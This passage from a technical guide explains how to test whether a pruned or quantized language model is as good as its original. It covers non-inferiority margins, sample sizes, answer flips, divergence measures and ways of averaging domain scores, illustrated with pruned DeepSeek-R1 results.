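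For the model pruned for all six domains, the FinanceIQ loss is far too large to be due to chance, and the USMLE loss is about equal to its one-run threshold. The LiveCodeBench and AgentBench losses are significant only if averaging removed a lot of noise. The results for each question would settle this without running either model again.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Most of the single-domain changes are too small to be significant, but that doesn't show that the pruned models are as good as the original. On a single run of AIME 2024, a real 10-point loss would go undetected about three times in four.

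Large tests can have the opposite problem of detecting losses that are too small to matter. In an example unrelated to compression, *NOLLI* (2026) uses logic puzzles in English and Korean and reports a detectable gap between the two languages for four models. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, and the paper treats scores within 10 points of each other as equivalent.

A claim of equivalence needs a margin, the largest loss the tester will accept. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model was about as good as its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and software vendors. None came with a numerical margin set in advance.

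Singh also analyzed 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. In about 70% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones, the data were insufficient either to detect a difference or to establish that the models were within 2 points of each other. Newer compression methods do less damage, but it takes many questions to confirm that a difference is small.

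### The non-inferiority test

An ordinary significance test assumes that the models are equal and looks for evidence of a difference. A non-inferiority test assumes that the compressed model's loss is at least as large as the margin and looks for evidence that it is smaller. At the one-sided 5% level, the compressed model passes if:

observed loss + 1.645 × SE < margin

The left-hand side is an upper limit on the plausible loss. In the example of 1,000 questions with 55 flips one way and 45 the other, it is 1 + 1.645 × 1.0, or about 2.6 points. The compressed model would pass if the margin were set at 3 points and fail if it were set at 2.

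The company that wants R1 to write short programs set its margin at 3 points. The version pruned for coding lost 2.21 points on LiveCodeBench. Wang's rule gives a standard error of 3.7 points for one run and at least 1.7 points for five, so the upper limit on the loss is between 5 and 8 points. The model fails the test, even though its measured loss is within the margin and not significantly different from zero.

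The version pruned for all six domains lost 5.69 points and fails more clearly. But its result doesn't quite prove that the true loss is more than 3 points, because even the best-case lower limit for the loss is 2.9 points.

### How many questions are enough

If the two models are really equally good, the number of questions needed is about:

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of flips / margin²

The 1.645 sets the 5% risk of passing a model whose loss equals the margin, and the 0.842 gives an equally good model an 80% chance of passing. With flips on 10% of the questions, ruling out a 1-point loss takes about 6,200 questions, and a 3-point loss about 690.

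These are minimums, because any real loss puts the compressed model closer to the 3-point margin. If the model is truly 1 point worse, it takes about 1,550 questions to show that it is less than 3 points worse. If it is truly 2 points worse, it takes about 6,200.

Singh uses the same formula for a two-sided test, which also has to rule out a gain larger than the margin. With that many questions, an equally good model would pass the two-sided test only about 60% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 8,600 questions for a 1-point margin and 950 for a 3-point margin. Someone replacing a model rarely needs to rule out an improvement, so the one-sided test is usually the better choice.

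A test needs more questions when compression flips more of its answers, even if it is an easier test. In Singh's data, compression typically flipped 4.8% of the answers on GPQA and 14.0% on MMLU, which is easier. With a 2-point margin, the formula gives about 2,160 questions for MMLU and 750 for GPQA, but GPQA Diamond has only 198.

Those models don't write long reasoning, and a reasoning model that samples its answers can flip more often by chance. Wang's rule implies flips on about 23% of LiveCodeBench problems for R1. At that rate, the company would need about 1,600 problems to test its 3-point margin with one run per problem, or at least 320 with five runs per problem. Combining recent LiveCodeBench problems with easy ones from *LiveCodeBench Pro* could provide enough. A small pilot would show how often the two models actually disagree.

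Testers can also save computing time by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B 10 times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. For 5,604 of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. The remaining questions still contained 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions. But the tester has to count the removed questions when calculating the loss, or a 3-point loss on the full test could look like 6 points. The shorter test would also miss any loss on questions the original model always gets right, so the final comparison should use the full test.

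### Test several domains at once

The more tests a suite contains, the more likely it is that at least one will show a significant loss by chance. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 26%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by six and test each result at the 0.8% level. This raises the one-run threshold for FinanceIQ from 2.4 to 3.2 points, so the 3.3-point loss is still significant, but only narrowly. The USMLE threshold rises from 1.4 to 1.9 points, so the 1.5-point loss of the model pruned for all six domains is no longer significant.

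Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the results into a single test for damage:

| Method | How it works | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Adds up the flips from all tests | Compression causes a similar loss everywhere |
| Max drop | Finds the test with the strongest evidence of a loss, and allows for having chosen the worst of several | The loss is in one test |
| Fisher | Combines the p-values of the separate tests | The pattern of damage is unknown |

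They applied these methods to compressed versions of several models, using up to six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. An 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B lost 0.11 points overall, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. The other two methods gave p-values of about 0.013, which suggests a real loss on one benchmark. Calling a model damaged if any of the three methods gives a p-value below 5% can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, so the tester should choose one method or correct the threshold beforehand.

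With this many questions, the methods can detect very small losses, such as a statistically significant loss of 0.3 points in a version of Llama-3.3 70B that stored its record of earlier tokens at lower precision. None of the tests detected a loss when the researchers reran Llama-3.1 8B or changed its serving software or hardware, although doing so flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers.

Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem when the compressed model must pass in every domain. Extra domains don't increase the risk of a false claim, but they make it harder for a good model to pass. If an equally good model has an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 26% chance of passing all six. Raising its chance of passing all six to 80% takes nearly twice as many questions in each domain.

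### Use Bayesian methods for small tests

The formulas with 1.96 and 1.645 assume that chance variation follows a bell curve. This is a good approximation for large tests but can be very inaccurate for small ones. If a model solves all 30 problems in a single run, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve. Their method first treats every true accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After S correct answers out of N, the probabilities of those accuracies follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the 95% interval runs from about 89% to 99.9%.

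In simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula available in standard software, did about as well as the Bayesian interval. For two models that answer the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian analysis. It can show, for example, a 90% probability that the compressed model scores less than 3 points below the original, which is closer to what a company wants to know than a p-value.

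A Bayesian analysis can also start from earlier evidence instead of treating all accuracies as equally likely. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the original model's results as the starting point for a quantized model when running the original takes a lot of compute. This might help to rank models with fewer runs, but it is a bad idea for an equivalence test because it assumes part of what the test is supposed to show.

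Suppose the original model solves a problem in 8 of 10 runs and the quantized model solves it in 2 of 10. Hariri and colleagues' formula estimates the quantized model's chance of solving the problem at 25% from its own runs. Counting the original's runs as prior evidence raises that estimate to 50%, which halves the estimated loss.

Their intervals also describe performance on the exact problems in the test. After 80 runs of AIME, the interval would be narrow, but it would not include the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

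### Measure consistency across repeated tries

Repeated runs show how consistently a model solves each problem, which the average score leaves out. Suppose the original model solves the same 80% of the problems in every run, while the compressed model has an 80% chance of solving each problem. Both average 80%, but the original solves 80% of the problems in all four of four runs, while the compressed model does so for only about 41%.

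Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of reliability on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 families of four, in which each question is a slightly changed version of the others. Every model answered each question six times. For a single question, the score pass^k is the probability that k tries chosen from the n recorded ones are all correct:

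pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here c is the number of correct tries, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. A question that a model gets right in five of six tries has a pass@1 of 83% but a pass^4 of only 33% (5 of the 15 choices). The strictest score multiplies the pass^4 values of the four questions in a family, so it measures how often a model would get all 16 tries right.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter score. The gap widened partly because small error rates add up over 16 tries. But it grew more than fourfold while the error margins grew only about threefold, so in this case the stricter score separated the two models more clearly.

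On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time. Taking a majority vote over several tries can fix many of a compressed model's occasional mistakes, but it can't help with a question the model always gets wrong.

A tester who has already run each question several times can calculate pass^k for the original and the compressed model without further runs. The number of tries, k, should match the intended use and be the same for both models. The comparison needs its own margin because a 3-point loss in average accuracy can mean a much larger loss in consistency.

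## Check how many answers changed when the score did not

A compressed model can score the same as the original and still get different questions right. A tester who saved both models' results on every question can check for this without running either model again.

### Gains and drops

A gain is a question that the original gets wrong and the compressed model gets right. A drop is the reverse, and every flip is either a gain or a drop. The original's correct answers are the questions both models get right plus the drops. The compressed model's correct answers are the questions both get right plus the gains. Subtracting the first total from the second gives:

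change in score = (gains − drops) / number of questions

Suppose a compressed model correctly answers 12 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions that the original model got wrong, but misses 14 that the original got right. Its score falls by only two questions, or about 1 percentage point, although 26 outcomes (13%) changed. The score would fall by the same amount if the compressed model missed two questions that the original got right and every other outcome stayed the same.

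*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses a two-by-two table of right and wrong answers to prove that a model's answers can change while its accuracy stays the same. In Dong and colleagues' GPQA results, DeepSeek-R1 got 29.1% of the questions wrong before pruning for science and 29.9% after. If the original and pruned models never missed the same question, 59% of the outcomes changed. The real figure is probably far lower, but the scores alone don't rule out 59%.

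In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) compared Clef with a 4-bit version of the same model. Clef is a 27-billion-parameter model from Cloudflare that picks one option from a list without writing any reasoning. On 31,275 questions, the 4-bit version got only six fewer right than the original. It missed 436 questions that the original got right and correctly answered 430 that the original missed.

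In another 134 cases, the model switched from one wrong answer to another. These don't count as flips here, but some studies include them, so published flip rates aren't always comparable. Such switches can still matter. If a bank used the model to sort customers' requests, each of the 1,000 changes would send a request to a different place.

### How many flips the original produces by itself

Some flips would happen without compression. If a model has a chance u of answering a question correctly, two runs give different outcomes with probability 2u(1 − u). That is 50% for a question the model gets right half the time, and 18% for one it gets right 90% of the time.

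Under Wang's rule, two runs of the same model differ on about p(1 − p) of a test's questions on average, where p is the model's score. For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond, this is 0.709 × 0.291, or 21%. Two runs of the uncompressed model would therefore differ on about 41 of the 198 questions, so the 26 flips in the example would not be evidence that compression changed anything.

Wang's rule is only approximate. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test for agents that use a scientific simulator, reports four runs of GPT-5.1 on the same 200 questions. The model was right in some runs and wrong in others on 59% of the questions, so two runs differed on 30% to 39% of them on average. The rule never gives more than 25%. In *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026), 16 runs of one reasoning setup all gave the same answer on only 457 of 1,000 questions.

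The baseline is much lower when a model always picks the most likely token. With that setting, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes on GSM8K word problems changed between two runs, with about as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured several causes of changed answers on 2,400 questions, using Clef and a smaller model of the same design. Restarting the server, switching to other serving software, or changing how many requests the server handled together changed between 0% and 0.9% of the answers. Quantization changed 0.9% to 2.1% at 8 bits and 3.5% to 5.8% at 4 bits. One restart isn't always enough to measure the baseline. When they started the same 4-bit version of Clef three times, two of the runs differed from each other on 4 answers, but each differed from the third on 22.

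For a reasoning model that samples its answers, the tester can calculate the baseline from repeated runs. If a model solves a question in c of K runs, the share of run pairs with different outcomes is:

2c(K − c) / (K(K − 1))

If a model answers a question correctly in four of five runs, 40% of the pairs of runs differ, with one correct and one wrong. The tester averages this percentage over all questions for each model, then counts how often a run of the original differs from a run of the compressed model.

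Let v be the compressed model's chance of solving a question. The expected flips between the models, minus the average of the two models' own baselines, then come to:

excess flips = mean of (u − v)²

Suppose the original model solves one question 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and compression swaps these two rates. Both models average 70%. Two runs of the same model differ on 34% of outcomes, while a run of the original and a run of the compressed model differ on 50%. The extra 16 percentage points equal the square of the 0.4 change in each question's solve rate. Compression therefore changed the model even though the score stayed the same.

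### Why gains and drops often cancel

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues were the first to count flips in compressed language models, in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They applied six quantization methods to models of that time and ran seven tests. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original models' accuracy, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

Compression corrects many of a model's mistakes, even though a wrong answer can also change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Llama-2 70B had an average margin of 0.76 on MMLU questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to reverse a narrow margin, so one kind of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

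If the model had 600 right and 400 wrong answers, 30 of the right ones and 53 of the wrong ones would change at these rates. For the score to stay the same, 30 of those 53 would have to become correct. Choosing at random among the other three options would correct only about 18. The explanation therefore also depends on the correct option being the model's second choice fairly often, which is plausible for questions the model nearly got right.

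### KL divergence and total variation

Flips depend only on the final answer. To detect smaller changes, researchers have the original and compressed models read the same text, usually written by the original, and compare their next-token probabilities.

One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Lotfi and colleagues used to find the tokens that quantization disturbs most. Another is total variation. With p(v) and q(v) again as the original's and the compressed model's probabilities for token v, it is:

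total variation = ½ × Σᵥ |p(v) − q(v)|

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. In these two examples, only tokens A and B are possible:

| Original (A / B) | Compressed (A / B) | Total variation | KL | Token flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 45% / 55% | 0.10 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 95% / 5% | 85% / 15% | 0.10 | 0.051 | No |

A token flip is a change in the most likely token. KL is larger in the second row, where no flip occurred, because it gives more weight to large relative changes in small probabilities. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) points out that KL is especially sensitive to probabilities near zero, which are common when quantization leaves very few bits.

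*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared both measures with the rate of token flips in 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations included quantization, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise to the weights. The ratio of the token-flip rate to the average total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore usually means the most likely token has changed at about 4% of positions.

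KL is harder to convert into token flips than total variation is. Doubling a small disturbance roughly doubles total variation and the number of token flips but quadruples KL, so token flips grow roughly with the square root of KL.

Averaging KL over many tokens can also hide differences in the number of token flips. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, and another has a KL of 1 at one token and 0 at the other 99. Both average 0.01, but the square roots add up to 10 in the first text and 1 in the second, so the first should have about ten times as many token flips. This is an extreme case, but Felicio found that the factor for converting KL into token flips varied about fourfold across models and texts.

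KL still works well when two compressed versions come from the same original and the tester uses the same text for both. Among such pairs whose token-flip rates differed by at least 10%, KL ranked 0.2% in the wrong order. When the numbers came from different models and texts, KL ranked 10.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation. Total variation was also off in a later test on code, where one new model had about 9% fewer token flips than its total variation would suggest.

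### Why a smaller divergence does not mean a better model

Neither measure takes the correct answer into account. In the first row of the table, the compressed model now prefers token B. This change may raise the score if B leads to the right answer or lower it if A does, but total variation and KL are the same in both cases.

In one example from Felicio, two methods of pruning Gemma-3-4B produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same rate of token flips. Accuracy fell by 33.3 points with one method and rose by 4.8 points with the other.

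Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested whether KL could rank quantized versions of the same model. They measured KL on Wikipedia text and compared it with the average score on a set of benchmarks. A perfect ranking would give a correlation of −1, because a higher KL should mean a lower score:

| Original model | Versions | Correlation, all versions | Versions close to the original | Correlation, close versions only |
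|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 28 | −0.72 | 17 | 0.00 |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 41 | −0.86 | 16 | −0.24 |

Badly damaged versions could be identified by their KL, but versions close to the original, which are the ones people normally choose between, could not be ranked by it. Among those close versions, KL still correlated with the number of flips (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral), but not significantly with the share of flips that were gains.

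The result is weaker than the table suggests. Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "close" so that the correlation below it would not be significant. They got similar results when they selected versions that kept at least 99% of the original's average score, but the scores of those versions hardly differ, and some of the remaining differences are noise, which no measure could predict. With only 17 versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The researchers work at ByteShape, which publishes quantized models, including one with a higher KL than the versions they compared it with, so they have a commercial interest in the finding.

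The failure may not apply fully to reasoning models. Nikolić and colleagues switched reasoning off for all the tests except one, a set of grade-school mathematics problems shown as images, which they ran on Qwen both with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, KL did correlate significantly with the score among the close versions (−0.51), and a higher KL went with a smaller share of gains. This could be chance, since it is one result out of many, but small changes might also do more harm in a long solution, where each step builds on earlier ones.

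### Whether flips matter if the score stays the same

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be able to replace the original without changing the answers users get. They also tested models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, with GPT-4 grading the answers out of 10. Llama-2 70B scored 7.43 at full precision and between 6.80 and 7.23 after quantization, although its accuracy on standard tests had barely changed. On a question about a satellite's orbit, only the full-precision version gave the answer and explanation that the researchers considered correct.

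This is some evidence that flips can be a sign of damage that accuracy doesn't show. But a few quantized versions of the smaller models scored higher than their originals, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. They also concede that their reading of the responses was subjective, and that flips may not lead to a visible loss in every use.

The opposing view is that most flips are harmless switches between answers the model was unsure of, and Blagojevich and Sunderland's data support it. In the smaller of their two models, the original version gave its chosen option a probability below 70% on 16% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed answers, depending on the quantized version.

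*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, November 2026) reported a similar result after comparing 8-bit and 6-bit copies of two small Qwen3 models on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 6-bit copies changed 15.8% and 9.8% of the answers, including changes from one wrong answer to another, while accuracy stayed within 0.3 points.

They then checked whether disagreement between the copies could identify wrong answers. For the smaller model, the disagreement score had a correlation of 0.83 with the uncertainty in the 8-bit copy's own probabilities, and combining the two added little. Random noise in the weights was about as informative as quantization. Many of the changed answers therefore seem to be ones where the model was nearly undecided, so almost any small disturbance could reverse them. But the smaller model got only half the questions right, so it was nearly undecided much more often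 than DeepSeek-R1 would be on most tests in the example suite.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) studied reward models, which score other models' responses. In one 4-bit version of a billion-parameter model, 60 of 2,985 decisions got worse and 59 got better. When reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, quantization changed their choice for 15% to 66% of problems, depending on the model and method. The final answer changed for only 3% to 10% of problems, because many solutions reached the same answer.

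Flips did more harm when some of the candidate answers were wrong but persuasive. Under one 4-bit method, 146 decisions by reward models with fewer than 8 billion parameters got worse and 54 got better. The same method tended to have a similar effect on a second family of models, but another method had the opposite effect there.

If all flips were exchanges between equally good guesses, gains and drops would roughly balance. They did for the 4-bit version of Clef, which had 436 drops and 430 gains. The same model in another 4-bit format had 762 drops and 560 gains. Both versions changed many answers, but only the second shows clear damage. A tester should compare gains with drops, using the paired tests described earlier, before calling the flips harmless.

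A compressed model that gains and loses equal numbers of correct answers can still cause harm if some mistakes are worse than others. A medical model might start getting a few rare diagnoses right and the same number of urgent ones wrong. Changed answers can also make earlier checks outdated. If a hospital's doctors approved the original model's answers to 500 common questions, their approval doesn't cover any answers that changed after compression.

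The argument that users rely on the old answers is strongest for models that always give the same output. DeepSeek-R1 may give two different answers when asked a difficult question twice. For such a model, compression is responsible only for changed answers beyond the number that differ between runs of the uncompressed model.

The most useful questions to inspect are those that the original model solved in every run and the compressed model never solved. If both models have the same chance of solving a question, five runs of each will produce this pattern at most about one time in a thousand. Reading the responses may reveal that the compressed model's failures share a topic or a type of mistake.

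### Which measure to use

| What the tester wants to know | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Whether the compressed model does the job as well | Task scores, with a margin set beforehand |
| Whether users or other software will get different answers | Flips beyond the baseline, plus changes from one wrong answer to another |
| Which of many versions are badly damaged | KL or total variation, on the same text for every version |
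| How versions from different reports compare | Total variation, if the reports give it |

Counting flips takes almost no extra work once the tester has run both models on the suite. KL and total variation are useful before that run because they can be computed by running the models on existing text, which takes much less computing time than generating thousands of long solutions.

The company that wants DeepSeek-R1 to write short programs could make several pruned versions with different calibration sets and run each one on the original model's solutions to older programming problems. It could then discard any version that diverges from the original much more than the rest do, and compare the remaining versions on separate programming tests. Neither Felicio nor Nikolić and colleagues tested models with deleted experts, so the company should also run a few of the discarded versions on those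 tests to check that they are worse.

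## Combine the domain scores without hiding a loss

When Dong and colleagues pruned DeepSeek-R1 for all six domains at once, its average score over the eight datasets fell from 67.20% to 61.47%. The pruned model kept 91.5% of the original's average, which supports their claim that it keeps over 90% of its performance. But it kept 99% of the original's score on GPQA and only 71% on FinanceIQ. A reader who saw only the average would miss that its error rate on FinanceIQ rose from 18% to 42%.

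### How the choice of average changes the result

These are the all-domain results for each dataset, in percent. The last column subtracts what a model could earn by guessing.

| Test | Original | Pruned for all six domains | Recovery | Recovery above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.08 | 75.94 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.67 | 61.98 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| HMMT | 44.38 | 42.50 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
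| LiveCodeBench | 63.32 | 57.63 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| GPQA | 70.91 | 70.36 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| USMLE | 92.66 | 91.20 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| FinanceIQ | 82.10 | 57.95 | 70.6 | 57.7 |
| AgentBench | 40.51 | 34.17 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

There are several reasonable ways to turn this table into one number:

| What counts equally | Overall recovery |
|---|---|
| Each of the eight datasets | 91.5% |
| Each of the six domains | 90.1% |
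| Each question | 88.1% |
| Each of the six domains, after subtracting chance | 87.9% |

Weighting the eight datasets equally gives mathematics three eighths of the total, because three of them are mathematics contests. Weighting the domains equally assumes that a user cares as much about finance as about coding. Weighting the questions equally gives the USMLE questions and FinanceIQ together 79% of the total, only because those tests are long.

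A company can instead weight each domain by its share of the company's requests. For a bank whose requests are 60% finance and 40% coding, weighted recovery would be 78%. The company that only wants R1 to write short programs can use the LiveCodeBench row instead of an average.

The four general-purpose averages differ by less than 4 points, and none of them shows that one domain did far worse than the rest. FinanceIQ accounts for more than half of the points lost, and recovery over the other seven datasets is 95.2%.

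The combined recovery also depends on whether a tester averages the scores before dividing or divides first. Suppose the original scores 90% and 10% on two tests, and the compressed model scores 90% and 5%. The averages are 50% and 47.5%, so recovery is 95%. But the separate recoveries are 100% and 50%, which average 75%. Averaging first gives more weight to tests with high scores, while dividing first makes small changes on very hard tests look large.

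*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, divides first and then takes a plain average of the recoveries. For speed and memory it uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root, so that a strong result can't hide a weak one as easily. A geometric mean would not help much here, because for R1's six domain recoveries it is 89.3%, compared with a plain average of 89.9%.

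### Subtract what guessing would earn

If c is the score a model would get by guessing, recovery above chance is:

(compressed score − c) / (original score − c)

If FinanceIQ has four options per question, c is 25%. The original model then scores 57.10 points above chance and the pruned model 32.95, so correcting for chance lowers recovery from 71% to 58%.

The correction matters most when the original model's score is already close to chance. Von Rad and colleagues used a method called Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. Its GPQA score fell from 33.33% to 23.30%, which counts as 70% recovery even though guessing would score slightly higher. The pruned model recovered only about 25% on each of the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH-500, so the published average for reasoning is 40%. Setting GPQA recovery to zero would reduce that average to 17%.

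Their main finding is that compression preserves knowledge better than reasoning, but part of this difference comes from points a model can get by guessing. After the same pruning, Llama recovered 66% of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but only 43% of its score above chance. That is still more than the 25% it recovered on the mathematics tests, so the finding holds, though the difference is smaller.

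The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. Subtracting 25% isn't enough if the model can rule out wrong options, because it then guesses better than chance. It is too much if the model often gives no readable answer, because an unreadable answer can't be right by luck. For example, if unreadable answers caused R1's entire loss on FinanceIQ, 29% of the pruned model's answers would be unreadable, and its expected score from guessing alone would be only about 18%. The corrected recovery would then be 71% again. A tester should therefore count unreadable answers before applying the correction.

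Recovery is a ratio of scores, and how far a score falls depends on how hard the questions are, so even a corrected recovery of 58% does not mean the model has kept 58% of its financial ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that a small change in a benchmark score can correspond to a large change in capability, or the reverse.

### When recovery is above 100%

DeepSeek-V3-0324, the study's non-reasoning model, scored 64.22% on FinanceIQ with all its experts and 72.26% after all-domain pruning, a recovery of 113%. This gain is outside the noise, unlike the gain on AIME 2024 in the version of R1 pruned for mathematics. On 1,000 questions, a difference of about 3 points would be significant.

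This case doesn't fit well with Dong and colleagues' suggestion that pruning can raise scores by removing irrelevant experts, which lets the model make better use of its knowledge of a field. Choosing which experts to keep using finance examples alone should remove irrelevant ones most effectively, but when they kept 128 of V3's experts this way, the pruned model scored 63.58%, slightly below the original. With only 64 experts chosen the same way, it scored 72.50%.

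Another possibility is that the original V3 often answered in a form the harness couldn't read, and some kinds of pruning happened to change how it wrote its answers. In that case, the pruned model could score higher without knowing more about finance. Regrading the saved responses with more tolerant rules would test this.

In an average, a gain in one domain can hide a loss in another. V3's average rose from 54.08% to 54.92% after all-domain pruning, while its LiveCodeBench score fell from 48.50% to 40.72%. A company that wanted the model for programming but relied on the average would conclude that the pruned model was slightly better.

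Capping each recovery at 100% stops gains from canceling losses, and lowers the average of V3's six domain recoveries from 101.9% to 96.4%. But a capped average is biased downward because it counts chance losses and ignores chance gains. Even an exact copy of the original would usually score below 100%. Showing the gains and losses separately is better.

### Whether six domains measure six abilities

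Averaging the domain scores makes more sense if the tests all measure the same thing. Psychologists have studied a similar question about mental tests since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability explained this.

Factor analysis is the usual way to look for such an ability. It starts with a table of many models' scores on many tests and looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would make the scores rise and fall together. With one factor, the equation is:

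score of model i on test j = loading of test j × factor value of model i + error

Factor analysis first puts the scores on a common scale with an average of zero. Each test's loading shows how strongly its score depends on the factor, and the error covers everything specific to that test, including noise. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of test scores with the most variance. It has no error term, so, as Kearns points out, it can count a test's formatting quirks as ability.

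Researchers report how much of the variance in scores the first factor or component explains. Even if K tests were unrelated, the first component would explain at least 1/K of the variance. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the share is:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For six tests with correlations of 0.7, that is 75%.

Several studies of language models have found a large first factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters also tended to score higher on this factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh used scores collected by Artificial Analysis, and a statistical check supported keeping only one factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer studied models released up to 2025.

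| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares are not directly comparable, because the studies used different methods and a high share is easier to reach with fewer tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of only 29 models, found three factors instead of one. According to Kearns, the largest factor explained 33% of the variance the tests had in common.

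A large first factor is useful for prediction. Kearns describes 2024 work by Ruan and colleagues on observational scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its scores on other tests. Ordinary scaling laws use the model's size or training computation instead. Across 77 models and seven benchmarks, the first component explained about 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three explained 96.7%. Those three components predicted performance on more complex tasks better than training computation or model size did.

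However, how dominant the factor looks depends on the method. Kearns analyzed 19 reasoning and language tasks from an older leaderboard. In a standard linear model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. An S-shaped relationship between ability and score is more realistic, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. With that relationship, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and about 37%.

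The factor may also weaken as models specialize. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. This is weak evidence because the later group had only four models, and with so few, the first component has to explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are.

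### A single scale for all benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this regularity to give each model one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index can still compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both benchmarks.

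The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. This adds a slope to the exam model used earlier to estimate how far a loss of ability lowers a score. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

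The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It rates a model only if that model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The current index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than their index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 is better at mathematics than its overall level suggests.

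A single scale would describe the pruned R1 badly. If all six domains have the same slope, its average loss of ability is about 0.34 in the exam model's units. That loss in every domain would lower the FinanceIQ score to 77% and the GPQA score to 63%. The actual scores are 58% on FinanceIQ and 70% on GPQA, so the average understates the damage to finance by 19 points and overstates the damage to science by 7.

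### Why compression can break the pattern

Although test scores are closely related, a tester who runs only two or three domains to save money can't predict the other scores precisely enough to show equivalence, even for ordinary models. Suppose scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.9 across models and a standard deviation of 20 points. Predicting one score from the other would still leave a typical error of 8.7 points (20 × √(1 − 0.9²)), nearly three times the 3-point margin in the earlier example.

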